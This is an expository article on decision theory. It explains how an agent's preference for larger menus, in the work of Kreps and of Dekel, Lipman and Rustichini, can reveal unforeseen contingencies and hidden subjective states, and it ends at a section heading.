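# Preference for Flexibility over Menus as Evidence of Unforeseen Contingencies

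## What is an unforeseen contingency, and why look for it in choices among menus?

An unforeseen contingency is a possibility that an agent does not think of when making a decision. Economists study such possibilities because people seem to plan around them routinely. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, point to contracts that assign broad rights instead of giving exact instructions, and to constitutions that their drafters deliberately left vague. Evidence is hard to obtain because an agent cannot report what it has not thought of, and asking about a particular possibility draws the agent's attention to it.

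Decision theorists have proposed looking for evidence of unforeseen contingencies in how much an agent values keeping its options open. An agent that suspects its picture of the future is incomplete has a reason to avoid committing early. This taste is called preference for flexibility, and it concerns how the agent ranks menus. A menu is a set of options that the agent chooses now and from which it will pick one option later. The reason for studying menus starts with the standard theory of choice and the point at which it breaks down.

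### Savage's states and acts

The statistician Leonard Savage published that theory in 1954. Write Ω for the set of states of the world and X for the set of consequences, a consequence being a complete description of how things turn out for the agent. An act is a function f from Ω to X, so it attaches a consequence to every state. The agent ranks acts. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, then there are a utility function u and a probability measure μ such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. With finitely many states, that is the sum

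Σ μ(ω) u(f(ω)), taken over all states ω in Ω.

An observer who sees only choices can thus infer the agent's beliefs and tastes, but cannot infer the states in the same way. The states are assumed at the start, because the acts that the agent ranks are functions of them.

A state must also settle the consequence of every act. Savage illustrated this with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and can break a doubtful sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer, or throw it away. The two states "good" and "rotten" give each act a definite result, unless the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would ruin the whole omelet. Savage handled that doubt by using four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to the culinary question. Adding states in this way can represent any doubt the cook can put into words, but not one that has never crossed the cook's mind.

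Savage knew that his theory, taken to its limit, would require a person to choose one plan for a whole life, taking every possible state into account. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. A small world is an incomplete description that the agent uses as if it were complete. Using it is harmless as long as what it omits does not affect the outcomes of the acts.

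### A revolution the agent never considered

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini give a small example in which the omitted part does matter. An agent can spend its money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti. It may rain, and there may be a revolution in Haiti.

| Act | Rain, Haiti calm | No rain, Haiti calm | Rain, revolution | No rain, revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy umbrella | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
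| Save | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 |

The agent has thought only about the weather, so it perceives two states, "rain" and "no rain", each of which combines two true states. These perceived states are enough to determine the payoffs of the umbrella (5 in rain, 6 otherwise) and the savings (0 in rain, 8 otherwise), because events in Haiti don't affect either. But they don't determine the payoff of the investment, which could be 10 or −100 in rain, so "rain" is not a state in Savage's sense.

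Modica, Rustichini and Tallon suggested filling the gap by supposing that the agent tacitly assumes a default, here that there will be no revolution. The agent then enters 10 for the investment whether it rains or not. Investing beats the alternatives in any weather, so the agent invests in Haiti however likely rain is. Suppose instead that the agent considers a revolution, that the payoffs are utilities, and that rain has an even chance. The umbrella is then worth 5.5, the savings 4 and the investment 10 − 110p, where p is the probability of revolution. The umbrella becomes the better choice once p exceeds roughly 4 percent, so a possibility that the agent would, on reflection, call unlikely is enough to reverse the decision.

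Paolo Ghirardato proposed a more cautious entry, the whole set {−100, 10}, which the agent then evaluates with more or less pessimism. The survey objects that this requires the theorist to specify in advance which results the agent regards as possible, when the aim is to infer them from the agent's choices.

Many omissions are harmless. A commuter choosing a route to work ignores most of what could delay the journey, such as construction sites and ambulances, but loses nothing if they have a good estimate of how long each route takes.

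### Unforeseen is different from ruled out

Dekel and colleagues distinguish overlooking a revolution from giving it probability zero, because an agent who gives an event probability zero has considered it. Their test is to tell the agent that there might or might not be a revolution. The remark carries no information, so an agent who has already ruled out a revolution has no reason to change course, while one who never thought of it may take their money out of Haiti. An unforeseen contingency can also be something the agent is able to imagine. In their view, the parties to a contract could typically include the missing contingencies if they took enough time, but they do not get around to it.

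Outside the thought experiment, remarks usually convey more than that, because speakers have reasons for making them. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who designs contracts for a supplier without being aware of all the costs the supplier might have. If the buyer has overlooked only very high costs, a supplier with such costs will mention them, because the contracts on offer would otherwise exclude that supplier. If the buyer has overlooked only very low costs, no supplier will mention them. A buyer who hears of a new possibility therefore also learns from the supplier's choice to mention it, so the test is reliable only when the speaker has no stake in the answer.

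In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2013) draws the same distinction in terms of choice. An event is null if changing what acts pay in that event never affects the agent's ranking of them. For an agent that gives revolution probability zero, revolution is null but its absence is not, because the agent cares what the investment pays if Haiti stays calm. For an agent unaware of revolution, both revolution and its absence are null. Such an agent ranks acts by coarser descriptions, such as "rain", in which a revolution is neither true nor false. Schipper acknowledges that, in practice, studying an act closely, including its fine print, may make someone aware of the event.

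The distinction matters for contracts. Short contracts are attractive partly because the near future is easier to foresee than the distant future. If distant contingencies were "unforeseen" only in the sense of having probability zero, the parties would see no harm in leaving them out, and so would not have this reason to prefer a short contract. Merely failing to think of a contingency would not give them this reason either, unless they suspected that they were missing something.

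### Knowing that something is missing

Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, calls the two conditions naive and introspective unawareness. Suppose Hal will buy a phone in six months, when models x, y and z will be on sale, and he has never heard of z. If he is naively unaware, he thinks x and y are the only models, so his ignorance of z gives him no reason to delay the choice. If he is introspectively unaware, he still cannot name z, but he would rather wait because he thinks he might learn of something better than x or y.

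*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells an old story about colonial India that looks like a case of the naive kind. A governor offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some locals began to breed cobras to collect it. Many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The governor had a complete plan for the world as he understood it and learned of the gap in his understanding only from the result.

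Introspection has a limit, too. A person may know that there is something they are unaware of, but cannot know which thing it is. This modest requirement causes surprising trouble for anyone who tries to model unawareness by describing the agent's knowledge directly. Let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows that event E holds, U(E) the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ the complement. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini imposed three conditions:

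- KU(E) = ∅. The agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
- U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent unaware of E is also unaware of its own unawareness of E.
- U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know it.

The last condition separates unawareness from ordinary ignorance. A basketball fan who missed the results knows that he does not know how Vancouver did against Sacramento. But if the idea of an NBA team in Toulouse has never occurred to him, he does not know whether the league plans one, and he does not notice that he does not know.

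Together, the conditions rule out unawareness in standard models. If the agent is unaware of E in some state, then by the second condition it is also unaware of U(E), and by the third it does not know that it does not know U(E). But the first condition makes "the agent does not know U(E)" true in every state, so that event is Ω, the event containing every state. The agent therefore does not know Ω in that state. Standard models assume that an agent always knows Ω, so U(E) must be empty for every E. Roughly, this happens because a state in these models is both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's own, when the agent's description should be less detailed.

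One response is to build models that keep the two descriptions separate. Another is to start from the agent's behavior and ask what view of the world would explain it, without trying to model the agent's mind realistically.

### A menu today, a dish later

Peter Fishburn had already suggested how an agent might reason without a list of external events. He took acts and consequences as given and built states from them, whereas Savage builds acts from given states and consequences. Each of Fishburn's states assigns a payoff to every act, so a state in the umbrella example is a list of three numbers. The agent can consider that investing might yield −100, the umbrella 5 and the savings 0 without having the concept of a Haitian revolution. An agent that cares only about its payoffs can reason with these states.

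The drawback is that, to explain a choice among three options, Savage's theorem would now require the agent to rank every function from triples of numbers to numbers. Most of those functions are artificial bets that nobody could offer, so no one could test the theory.

Choices among menus give an observer a way to study unforeseen contingencies. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini describe an agent who must choose now the menu from which it will order dinner on a night several months away. The agent has an ex ante preference over menus today and will have an ex post preference over single dishes at the table. The observer needs to know which dishes exist and how the agent ranks sets of them, but does not have to supply a list of states.

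Suppose first that the agent is sure of its later taste. A menu is then worth as much as its best dish. If the agent knows it will like steak at least as much as fish, {steak, fish} is worth the same as {steak}. If it knows it will prefer fish, {steak, fish} is worth the same as {fish}. The two-dish menu therefore never ranks strictly above both single-dish menus.

An agent unsure of its future tastes may value a menu more than any single option on it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be hungry or not. Steak is worth 10 to it when hungry and 2 when not, while fish is worth 4 when hungry and 6 when not. Committing to steak gives 6 on average and committing to fish gives 5, but keeping both open gives 8, because the agent orders steak when hungry and fish when not. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied rankings in which a menu is at least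 as good as each of its subsets and the union of two menus may be strictly better than either. He proved that an observer can treat an agent with such a ranking as if it had a hidden list of possible future tastes.

This diner, however, foresees both moods. According to the survey *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), Kreps left unawareness implicit in 1979 and made the connection explicit only later. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, Kreps (1992) asked what behavior would show that a person expects surprises, and proposed asking the person "how much flexibility he wishes to preserve in the future". Someone who expects surprises will not want to fix every later action today, even if the plan can depend on every circumstance they can foresee.

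In the umbrella example, suppose the agent must tell a broker today how to place money next month, when everyone will know the true state. If the agent is convinced that only the weather matters and that the investment pays 10 regardless, it will write "invest, rain or shine" and would pay nothing for the right to choose later. If it suspects that its two states are too coarse, it will pay to keep the umbrella and the savings available, even though it cannot say what might go wrong with the investment.

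Indifference to a larger menu is also informative. If adding an option leaves the agent indifferent, the agent sees no circumstance in which that option would beat everything already on the menu. By going through many menus, an observer could learn which options the agent thinks it might come to need, without mentioning revolutions or any other event. Kreps therefore proposes that when an agent cannot list the states, its preference for keeping options open may reveal possibilities it senses but cannot describe.

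## How does Kreps derive hidden states from a taste for larger menus?

In his 1979 paper, Kreps gave exact conditions under which an agent ranks menus as if it had a list of possible future tastes, and showed how to construct such a list from the ranking. He worked with a finite set of options and left out the empty menu.

### Three conditions on the ranking

Write x ∼ x′ when the agent is indifferent between menus x and x′, and x ∪ x′ for the menu containing everything on either. Kreps's conditions are:

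- Order: the ranking is complete and transitive, so the agent can compare any two menus and its comparisons never run in a circle.
- Monotonicity: if x contains x′, then x is at least as good as x′.
- Ordinal submodularity: if x ∼ x ∪ x′, then x ∪ x″ ∼ x ∪ x′ ∪ x″ for every menu x″.

The name of the last condition follows Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*. Under this condition, if adding x′ to x has no value, then adding x′ to any larger menu containing x has no value either. Suppose a diner would pay nothing to have chicken added to a menu of steak and fish. Presumably the diner doesn't foresee a mood in which they would prefer chicken to both. Adding soup to the menu can't create such a mood, so adding chicken should still have no value.

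Some agents who seem sensible violate this condition. Suppose a traveler packs for rain, sun or freezing weather and judges a suitcase by how well it would serve in the worst case. The traveler will wear one garment, and a raincoat, a sunhat and a parka each suit only one kind of weather. Adding the sunhat to a suitcase with only the raincoat has no value, because the traveler would still have nothing suitable for freezing weather. Adding it to a suitcase with the raincoat and the parka does have value, because the traveler would then be prepared for all three. Kreps's theorem therefore doesn't apply to this traveler, even though the traveler never objects to having more options.

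### The theorem and two dishes

Kreps proved that a ranking meets the three conditions exactly when there are a finite set S of states and a utility U(z, s) for each option z in each state s such that the agent ranks menus by

V(x) = Σ max U(z, s), where the maximum is over options z in x and the sum is over states s in S.

In each state, the agent takes the best option on the menu. The menu's value today is the sum of the utilities of these choices across states.

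Any such formula satisfies the conditions. Adding options can't lower the maximum in any state, which gives monotonicity. If adding x′ to x leaves the total unchanged, it leaves every term unchanged, so in every state x already offers something as good as the best option in x′. Any larger menu containing x does too, which gives ordinal submodularity.

Kreps gives the example of a diner who will like steak best with probability 0.9 and chicken best otherwise. If the preferred dish has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, then after weighting by probability, steak contributes 0.9 in the first state and chicken contributes 0.1 in the second. The menu {steak} is therefore worth 0.9, {chicken} 0.1, and {steak, chicken} 1.

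The observer sees only the ranking of these three menus. Even the number 0.9 is ambiguous, since a state with probability 0.5 in which steak had utility 1.8 would contribute the same amount. The utilities in Kreps's formula combine how likely a state is with how much the choice matters in it.

### Building the states

The harder direction is to derive the states from the ranking. Kreps's main tool is a relation between menus in which x dominates x′ if x ∼ x ∪ x′, meaning that someone who already has x gains nothing from adding x′. Every menu dominates its own subsets.

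If x dominates both x′ and x″, it also dominates their union. Since x′ adds no value to x, ordinal submodularity implies that it adds none to x ∪ x″ either. And x ∪ x″ is only as good as x, so the agent is indifferent between x and x ∪ x′ ∪ x″. The union of all the sets that x dominates is therefore the largest set it dominates, f(x). This set contains x, and the agent is indifferent between x and f(x).

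Two further properties follow. If y contains x, then f(y) contains f(x), because whatever adds nothing to x also adds nothing to y. Applying f twice gives the same result as applying it once, because f(x) already contains every option that would add nothing to it. Mathematicians call a function with these properties a closure operator, and a menu s with f(s) = s is closed. Adding any missing option to a closed menu makes it strictly better.

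If f(x) contains f(x′), then x is at least as good as x′, because preferences are monotone and each menu is exactly as good as its enlarged version. If f(x) strictly contains f(x′), then x is strictly better. Otherwise x′ would dominate everything in f(x), so f(x′) would contain all of f(x).

Kreps introduces one state for each closed menu s. In that state, every option in s has utility 0 and every other option has utility 1. A menu x has utility 0 in state s if all its options lie in s, and 1 otherwise. One can think of state s as one in which an agent that had kept only the options in s would regret it.

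These scores determine f(x), the smallest closed menu in whose state x scores 0. Suppose x scores at least as high as x′ in every state. Since x scores 0 in the state f(x), so does x′, so x′ lies inside f(x) and the agent likes x at least as much as x′. If x also scores higher in some state, then f(x) is strictly larger than f(x′) and the agent strictly prefers x. The agent's ranking of menus is therefore consistent with the scores.

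For the diner who ranks {steak, chicken} above {steak} and {steak} above {chicken}, all three menus are closed, because adding the missing dish always helps. The construction gives three states:

| State | Utility of steak | Utility of chicken | Score of {steak} | Score of {chicken} | Score of {steak, chicken} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {steak} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {chicken} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
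| {steak, chicken} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last state adds nothing to any menu's value, since every menu scores 0 in it. The other two are the moods of Kreps's example, each labeled by the dish the diner would not want. Adding up the scores gives 1 for steak alone, 1 for chicken alone and 2 for the menu with both, which wrongly ties steak with chicken. Weighting the chicken-labeled state by 0.9 and the steak-labeled one by 0.1 restores the values 0.9, 0.1 and 1.

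### Why the sum adds nothing

Suitable weights always exist, because they only have to reproduce the order of the menus. One way to construct them is to number the levels of the ranking 0, 1, 2 and so on from the best menus down, choose a number n greater than the number of states, and assign weights to the closed menus from best to worst. A closed menu at level r gets the weight n^r minus the total weight of the closed menus that strictly contain it. There are fewer than n of those menus, and each has a weight of at most n^(r−1) because it is strictly better. Their total is therefore less than n^r, so the new weight is positive.

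With these weights, a menu at level r scores 0 in states whose weights total n^r, so its value is the total weight of all states minus n^r. The amount subtracted is larger for worse menus and the same for menus at the same level. For the two dishes, with n = 4, the weights are 1 for {steak, chicken}, 3 for {steak} and 15 for {chicken}. The menus {steak, chicken}, {steak} and {chicken} are worth 18, 15 and 3. The ranking is the same as before, but {steak} now provides about 83 percent of the value of {steak, chicken} instead of 90 percent.

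Nehring (1999) gave a simple proof of Kreps's theorem using conjugate Möbius inversion, a general formula that computes the weights of the hidden states from the values of the menus.

Kreps also considered aggregators that combine the best utilities by any strictly increasing rule. He showed that they fit exactly the same rankings as the sum, so using a sum places no further restriction on how the agent behaves. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with three options, which can again be dishes. There is a steak state, a chicken state and a fish state, and each dish is worth 2 in its own state and 1 in the others. The agent multiplies the best utilities available in the steak and chicken states and adds the best utility available in the fish state. No rescaling turns that rule into a sum, but a sum over three different states produces the same ranking if steak is worth 3, 0 and 4 in them,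 chicken 0, 3 and 4, and fish 1, 1 and 5.

| Menu | Multiply, then add | Sum over the new states |
|---|---|---|
| Any single dish | 3 | 7 |
| Fish with either steak or chicken | 4 | 9 |
| Steak and chicken | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 6 | 11 |

An observer cannot tell from these choices whether the agent treats its future moods separately, as a sum would imply, or thinks some of them reinforce each other.

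The aggregator can even be a minimum. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, asked what monotonicity delivers without Kreps's submodularity condition. Their answer is an extreme pessimist, uncertain about its own future tastes, who values each menu by the worst state:

V(x) = min over s of max over z in x of U(z, s).

With finitely many options, the states are easy to construct from any menu values V that respect monotonicity. Each menu y gets a state in which every option in y has utility V(y) and every other option has the highest value that any menu reaches. In that state, a menu x is worth V(y) if all its options are in y, and the highest value otherwise. By monotonicity, no menu containing x is worth less than x itself, so the lowest value x takes across the states is V(x).

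Both the traveler with the suitcase and Kreps's diner fit this formula. Suppose the diner considers one mood in which steak is worth 0.9 and chicken 1, and another in which steak is worth 1 and chicken 0.1. The worst cases are 0.9 for {steak}, 0.1 for {chicken} and 1 for both dishes together. These match the values in Kreps's example, but without any probabilities. In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues suggested the minimum as a natural way to express a stronger aversion to unforeseen contingencies. But when menus contain only definite options, every preference that satisfies monotonicity fits the formula, so a fit doesn't show that an agent has this stronger aversion. Later choices from the menu might help, since Gorno and Natenzon find that their pessimist would choose differently from an agent in Haluk Ergin's model of costly contemplation.

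Dropping monotonicity as well removes the last restriction. An agent on a diet may prefer {salad} to {salad, cake}, and a formula can accommodate this by subtracting the best utility in some states instead of adding it. Gorno (2010), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, proved that every ranking of menus from a finite set has an additive formula of this kind. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique showed that it needs at most 2(2^n − 1) states for n options, which is 6 for two dishes and 2,046 for ten. Because such a formula always exists, its existence is no evidence about the agent. In Kreps's theorem, the evidence comes from monotonicity and ordinal submodularity, which an agent could violate.

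### From uncertain tastes to unforeseen contingencies

When Kreps reinterpreted his model in 1992, he supposed that the agent can list some circumstances but suspects that each covers several cases the agent cannot tell apart.

As Dekel and colleagues set out the model, the agent ranks contracts. A contract c assigns a menu c(t) to each circumstance t that the agent can describe. A contract that leaves only one option in every circumstance is a contingent plan. Under suitable axioms, the agent values a contract by

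V(c) = Σ Σ max U(z, s, t), where the maximum is over options z in c(t) and the sums are over circumstances t and hidden states s.

Each pair (s, t) is a finer version of circumstance t, and together the pairs serve as the agent's estimate of the true state space. The agent expects to learn which pair holds before choosing from the menu.

The investor from the Haiti example shows what such contracts can reveal. The investor can describe only "rain" and "no rain", which it thinks are equally likely. Suppose it also vaguely suspects that the investment will lose 100 about one time in ten, whatever the weather, for reasons it can't identify. The best contingent plan is to buy the umbrella if it rains and save otherwise, which is worth 6.5 on average. A contract that leaves all three options open in both kinds of weather is worth 9.65, because the investor will invest when that looks safe and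 otherwise buy the umbrella or save.

An observer could learn more by removing options from the menu one at a time. Dropping the savings when it rains, or the umbrella when it is dry, makes the menu no worse for the agent, because the other fallback is better in that weather. Dropping the investment or the better fallback makes it worse in either weather. The observer can conclude that the agent allows for at least two hidden cases in each kind of weather, one in which it would want to invest and another in which it would not. The ranking doesn't identify the bad case as a revolution, since a bank failure or a new tax would fit equally well.

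Kreps cautioned that choices among menus cannot show whether the agent itself foresees the hidden states, as Epstein, Marinacci and Seo note in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* (2007). Each hidden state is a list of how good every option would be, as in Fishburn's construction, but the agent only has to rank menus or contracts that someone could offer.

Kreps's method still needs a complete list of options. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, makes this dependence explicit by building states from the options alone. Each state specifies which option the agent would take from every menu. With three dishes there are 24 states, and only six of them correspond to a strict ranking of the dishes. In some of the others, the agent takes steak over chicken, chicken over fish and fish over steak. If the agent discovers a fourth dish, each old state splits into several new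 ones, according to what the agent would take from menus that include the new dish. An agent that has never heard of an option cannot rank the menus that contain it, so Kreps's method can't reveal what the agent thinks of that option.

How literally one takes the hidden states matters for contracts. Dekel and colleagues note that these states resemble the facts in a standard explanation of incomplete contracts, which both parties can observe but cannot prove in court. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that a mechanism can induce the parties to reveal such facts, so the lack of proof need not make the contract less effective. Their argument assumes that the parties correctly anticipate the payoffs they may face. That assumption is reasonable if the agent foresees the hidden states but has no names for their causes, but not if the states exist only in the observer's formula.

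### Many sets of states for one ranking

Kreps's theorem guarantees only that some set of hidden states fits the agent's preferences over menus. Knowing which states they are would help if they are supposed to describe what the agent senses but cannot name.

Suppose a diner chooses among menus made up of hot, medium and mild curry. The diner values the three curries at 2, 1 and 0 in one mood, and at 0, 1 and 2 in the other. A menu's value is the sum of the best utilities it offers in the two moods, which is 2 for any single curry, 3 for medium with either of the others, and 4 for hot and mild together. Adding medium to the menu of hot and mild doesn't raise its value, because medium is never the favorite.

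Kreps's construction, applied to the same ranking, leads to different states. The closed menus are the three single curries, the two pairs that include medium, and the full menu. Leaving out the idle state of the full menu, five states remain, and in each of them the diner finds some curries good and the rest worthless:

| State | Good curries | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| {hot} | medium, mild | 2 |
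| {mild} | hot, medium | 2 |
| {medium} | hot, mild | 1 |
| {hot, medium} | mild | 1 |
| {medium, mild} | hot | 1 |

A single curry is now worth 4, a menu of medium and one other curry is worth 6, and any menu with both hot and mild is worth 7. The ranking of menus is the same as before. The two sets of states have no ex post preference in common, because the diner strictly ranks all three curries in every state of the first set and is indifferent between at least two of them in every state of the second. Combining the two sets gives a third set, with seven states, that also produces this ranking.

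Some conclusions hold for every set of states that fits the ranking. Since adding mild improves the menu {hot, medium}, mild must be strictly best in at least one state. Since adding medium does not improve {hot, mild}, medium cannot be strictly best in any state. The function f records all facts of this kind, and the ranking determines f uniquely.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show how to use f to find the smallest number of states needed when the aggregator can be any strictly increasing rule. They list the closed menus, discard any that is the overlap of others, and find the largest group of remaining menus in which none contains another. The size of that group is the minimum number of states. For the curries, {medium} is discarded because it is the overlap of {hot, medium} and {medium, mild}. The largest group has two members, such as {hot} and {mild}, so two states are enough. One state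 is enough only if the closed menus form a chain, each inside the next, as they do for a diner who is sure of their later taste.

However, the smallest number of states need not be the number the agent has in mind. Dekel and colleagues point out, using a diner who simply prefers longer menus, that two sets of states can represent the same ranking even when one strictly contains the other. An observer who took more hidden states to mean more worry about unforeseen contingencies could therefore declare one diner more worried than another, although both rank all menus the same way.

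Kreps characterized the changes to the states that leave a ranking intact, but Dekel and colleagues see no simple or useful way to state that characterization. They expect the resulting ambiguity about the states to cause trouble in applications. One cannot ask how likely an agent thinks a hidden state is before settling which states there are. Describing what both parties to a contract know, and whether they started from the same beliefs, also requires a common set of states.

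## How do menus of lotteries make the hidden states unique?

An observer cannot identify an agent's hidden states from how the agent ranks menus of definite options. In their 2001 paper, Dekel and colleagues let the agent rank menus of lotteries instead. A lottery yields each of several prizes with a stated probability. They proved that only one set of states then fits the agent's ranking if every ex post preference obeys expected utility theory, which means that it ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average utility of their prizes.

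### A coin flip that separates two explanations

Their example is again an agent who simply prefers longer menus. With three items, two different sets of states fit this ranking: "tied" states, in which the agent has one favorite and likes the other two items equally, and "strict" states, in which it has no ties.

| Item | Tied A | Tied B | Tied C | Strict A | Strict B | Strict C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
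| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding up the best available utility in each state gives 4, 5 and 6 for menus of one, two and three items if the states' rankings have ties, and 3, 5 and 6 if the rankings are strict. Either way, larger menus are better and menus of the same size are equally good.

The agent now faces a menu with item 1 and a coin flip between items 2 and 3. We then add a coin flip between items 1 and 2 to the menu.

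| State | Item 1 | Flip between 2 and 3 | Flip between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tied B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tied C | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Strict A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strict B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Strict C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With tied states, the menu is worth 5 before and after the addition, because the new lottery never beats both of the others. With strict states, the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5, because the new lottery is the best option in state B. So only an agent with strict states would prefer the larger menu to the original.

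Lotteries help identify the hidden states because their value depends on how much the agent likes each prize, not only on which prize it likes best. Two agents who rank all menus of definite items the same way can still rank menus of lotteries differently.

Diners don't order a coin flip between steak and fish, so the example may look artificial. Dekel and colleagues reply that a diner mostly cares about spices, temperature and texture, and that choosing a dish is a gamble on those qualities, although the probabilities would be the diner's own estimates. They add that lotteries are easy to create and imagine, and that applications to games would need them.

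### What the agent has to accept

The observer could simply assume that the agent has a set of possible future tastes and a probability for each. Dekel and colleagues preferred to find out which behavior that assumption commits the agent to. They had a precedent in Savage's theory, whose axioms allowed Daniel Ellsberg to identify the one that people violate when they dislike unknown odds. If unforeseen contingencies cause behavior that the model of hidden states cannot explain, that behavior must violate one of the model's axioms or an assumption built into its setup. Two of the axioms carry over from Kreps: order, here called weak order, and monotonicity. The others are:

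- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers one menu to another, it still does after a small enough change to either.
- Nontriviality: the agent strictly prefers some menu to some other menu.
- Indifference to randomization: the agent gains and loses nothing if it may also choose any lottery over the options on a menu.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers x to y, it also strictly prefers a mixture of x and z to the same mixture of y and z, for every menu z.

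Weak order is the usual consistency requirement. Continuity rules out an agent for whom a one-in-a-billion change in a probability always matters. For this axiom, the distance between two menus is the farthest that any lottery in either menu lies from the nearest lottery in the other. Nontriviality excludes only an agent that is indifferent among all menus, and such an agent's choices could not reveal any states.

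Indifference to randomization is reasonable for a diner who expects to follow expected utility theory when ordering. In any mood, a coin flip between steak and fish is worth the average of the two, so it can't be worth more than the better dish.

Independence is a more demanding assumption. A half-and-half mixture of two menus contains every coin flip between an option from one and an option from the other. For example, mixing {steak, fish} with {soup} gives a menu of two lotteries, a flip between steak and soup and a flip between fish and soup. Why should someone who prefers {steak, fish} to {steak} still prefer the first menu after both are mixed with {soup}?

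Suppose first that a coin flip decides which menu the agent receives. Heads gives {steak, fish} in one case and {steak} in the other, while tails gives {soup} in both. The cases differ only if the coin lands heads, so the agent should rank them the same way it ranks {steak, fish} and {steak}. This is the standard argument for independence.

Flipping a coin over menus is as good as having a menu of coin flips, even though the menu of coin flips makes the agent choose before the coin lands. If a fair coin decides between the menus {steak, fish} and {soup}, a diner in a mood for steak will choose steak when {steak, fish} comes up. Given a menu of coin flips instead, the same diner will, by expected utility theory, choose the flip between steak and soup over the flip between fish and soup. Both procedures therefore give the diner an even chance of steak or soup. The same reasoning applies to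 a diner in a mood for fish.

The agent must be confident that its later choices will obey expected utility theory and must not care when the coin lands, but it does not need to know what might make it want fish. Dekel and colleagues stress this because it makes independence reasonable even for an agent that cannot list the states of the world.

Independence also implies indifference to randomization. Let c be the menu of all lotteries between steak and fish. A half-and-half mixture of {steak, fish} with c is also c, because every lottery in c gives steak or fish at least half the time, and so is an even mixture of that dish and some lottery in c. If the agent strictly preferred c to {steak, fish}, then by Independence it would keep that preference after both menus were mixed evenly with c, which would mean strictly preferring c to itself. The opposite preference leads to the same contradiction.

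Together with monotonicity, independence even implies Kreps's condition that an addition worth nothing to a menu is worth nothing to any larger menu. Suppose x′ adds nothing to x but would improve x ∪ x″. Mixing equally with x preserves the improvement, so the agent strictly prefers

½x + ½(x ∪ x′ ∪ x″) to ½x + ½(x ∪ x″).

Since x is as good as x ∪ x′, the agent is also indifferent between the less preferred menu and ½(x ∪ x′) + ½(x ∪ x″). But the latter contains everything in ½x + ½(x ∪ x′ ∪ x″), so by monotonicity it cannot be worse. Kreps had to assume the condition, but here it follows from how the agent treats lotteries.

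### One set of states for each ranking

The general formula resembles Kreps's, with expected utilities in place of utilities:

V(x) = u(m₁(x), m₂(x), …),

where m_s(x) is the highest expected utility that any lottery in x offers in state s, and u is the aggregator. Dekel and colleagues count only relevant states. A state is relevant if the agent sometimes strictly prefers one menu to another although both offer the same best utility in every other state. Without this requirement, one could add idle states freely.

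Such a formula exists exactly when the agent's ranking satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality and indifference to randomization. The theorem requires neither independence nor monotonicity, so it also covers agents who sometimes prefer commitment.

If the agent's ranking has a representation of this kind with finitely many states, every other such representation contains the same ex post preferences. With infinitely many states, the set of ex post preferences is unique up to closure, so two sets can differ only in states that others approximate arbitrarily closely. For example, if each state is a weight between 0 and 1 that the agent might give to price over quality, an observer could not tell whether the agent has a state for every weight or only for the rational ones.

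The aggregator is then also unique over achievable utilities, except that one may list the states in a different order, measure utility in a state on a different scale, or change the values assigned to menus without changing their ranking.

The pessimist and Kreps's diner behave identically on menus of definite dishes, but they can differ when menus include lotteries. Suppose the choice is between steak and a lottery that gives steak with probability 0.9 and chicken otherwise. Kreps's diner values steak at 0.9 and chicken at 0.1, so the lottery is worth 0.82 and the diner prefers steak. The pessimist judges each option by the worse of two moods (steak 0.9 and chicken 1, or steak 1 and chicken 0.1). Steak is worth 0.9 in its worse mood, while the lottery is worth 0.91 in both, so the pessimist prefers the lottery as a hedge.

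Adding independence gives the additive formula. With finitely many states, V(x) is a weighted sum of the best expected utilities m_s(x), and with infinitely many it is the integral

V(x) = ∫ max U(β, s) μ(ds), where the maximum is over lotteries β in x.

The measure μ assigns a weight to each set of states. If the agent's preferences also satisfy monotonicity, no weight is negative. As in Kreps's formula, the weights are not probabilities.

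Unlike in Kreps's setting, using a sum now restricts behavior. The agent from the earlier example multiplies the best utilities in the steak and chicken states and adds the best utility in the fish state. Each dish is worth 2 in its own state and 1 in the others. Steak alone and chicken alone are each worth 3 to this agent, but a coin flip between them is worth 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25. The additive formula that matched this agent on every menu of definite dishes assigns the flip a value of 7, the same as steak or chicken. An agent who is indifferent between committing to steak and committing to chicken, but prefers committing to a coin flip between them, violates independence and so cannot be adding up utilities.

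### Why two sets of states cannot both fit

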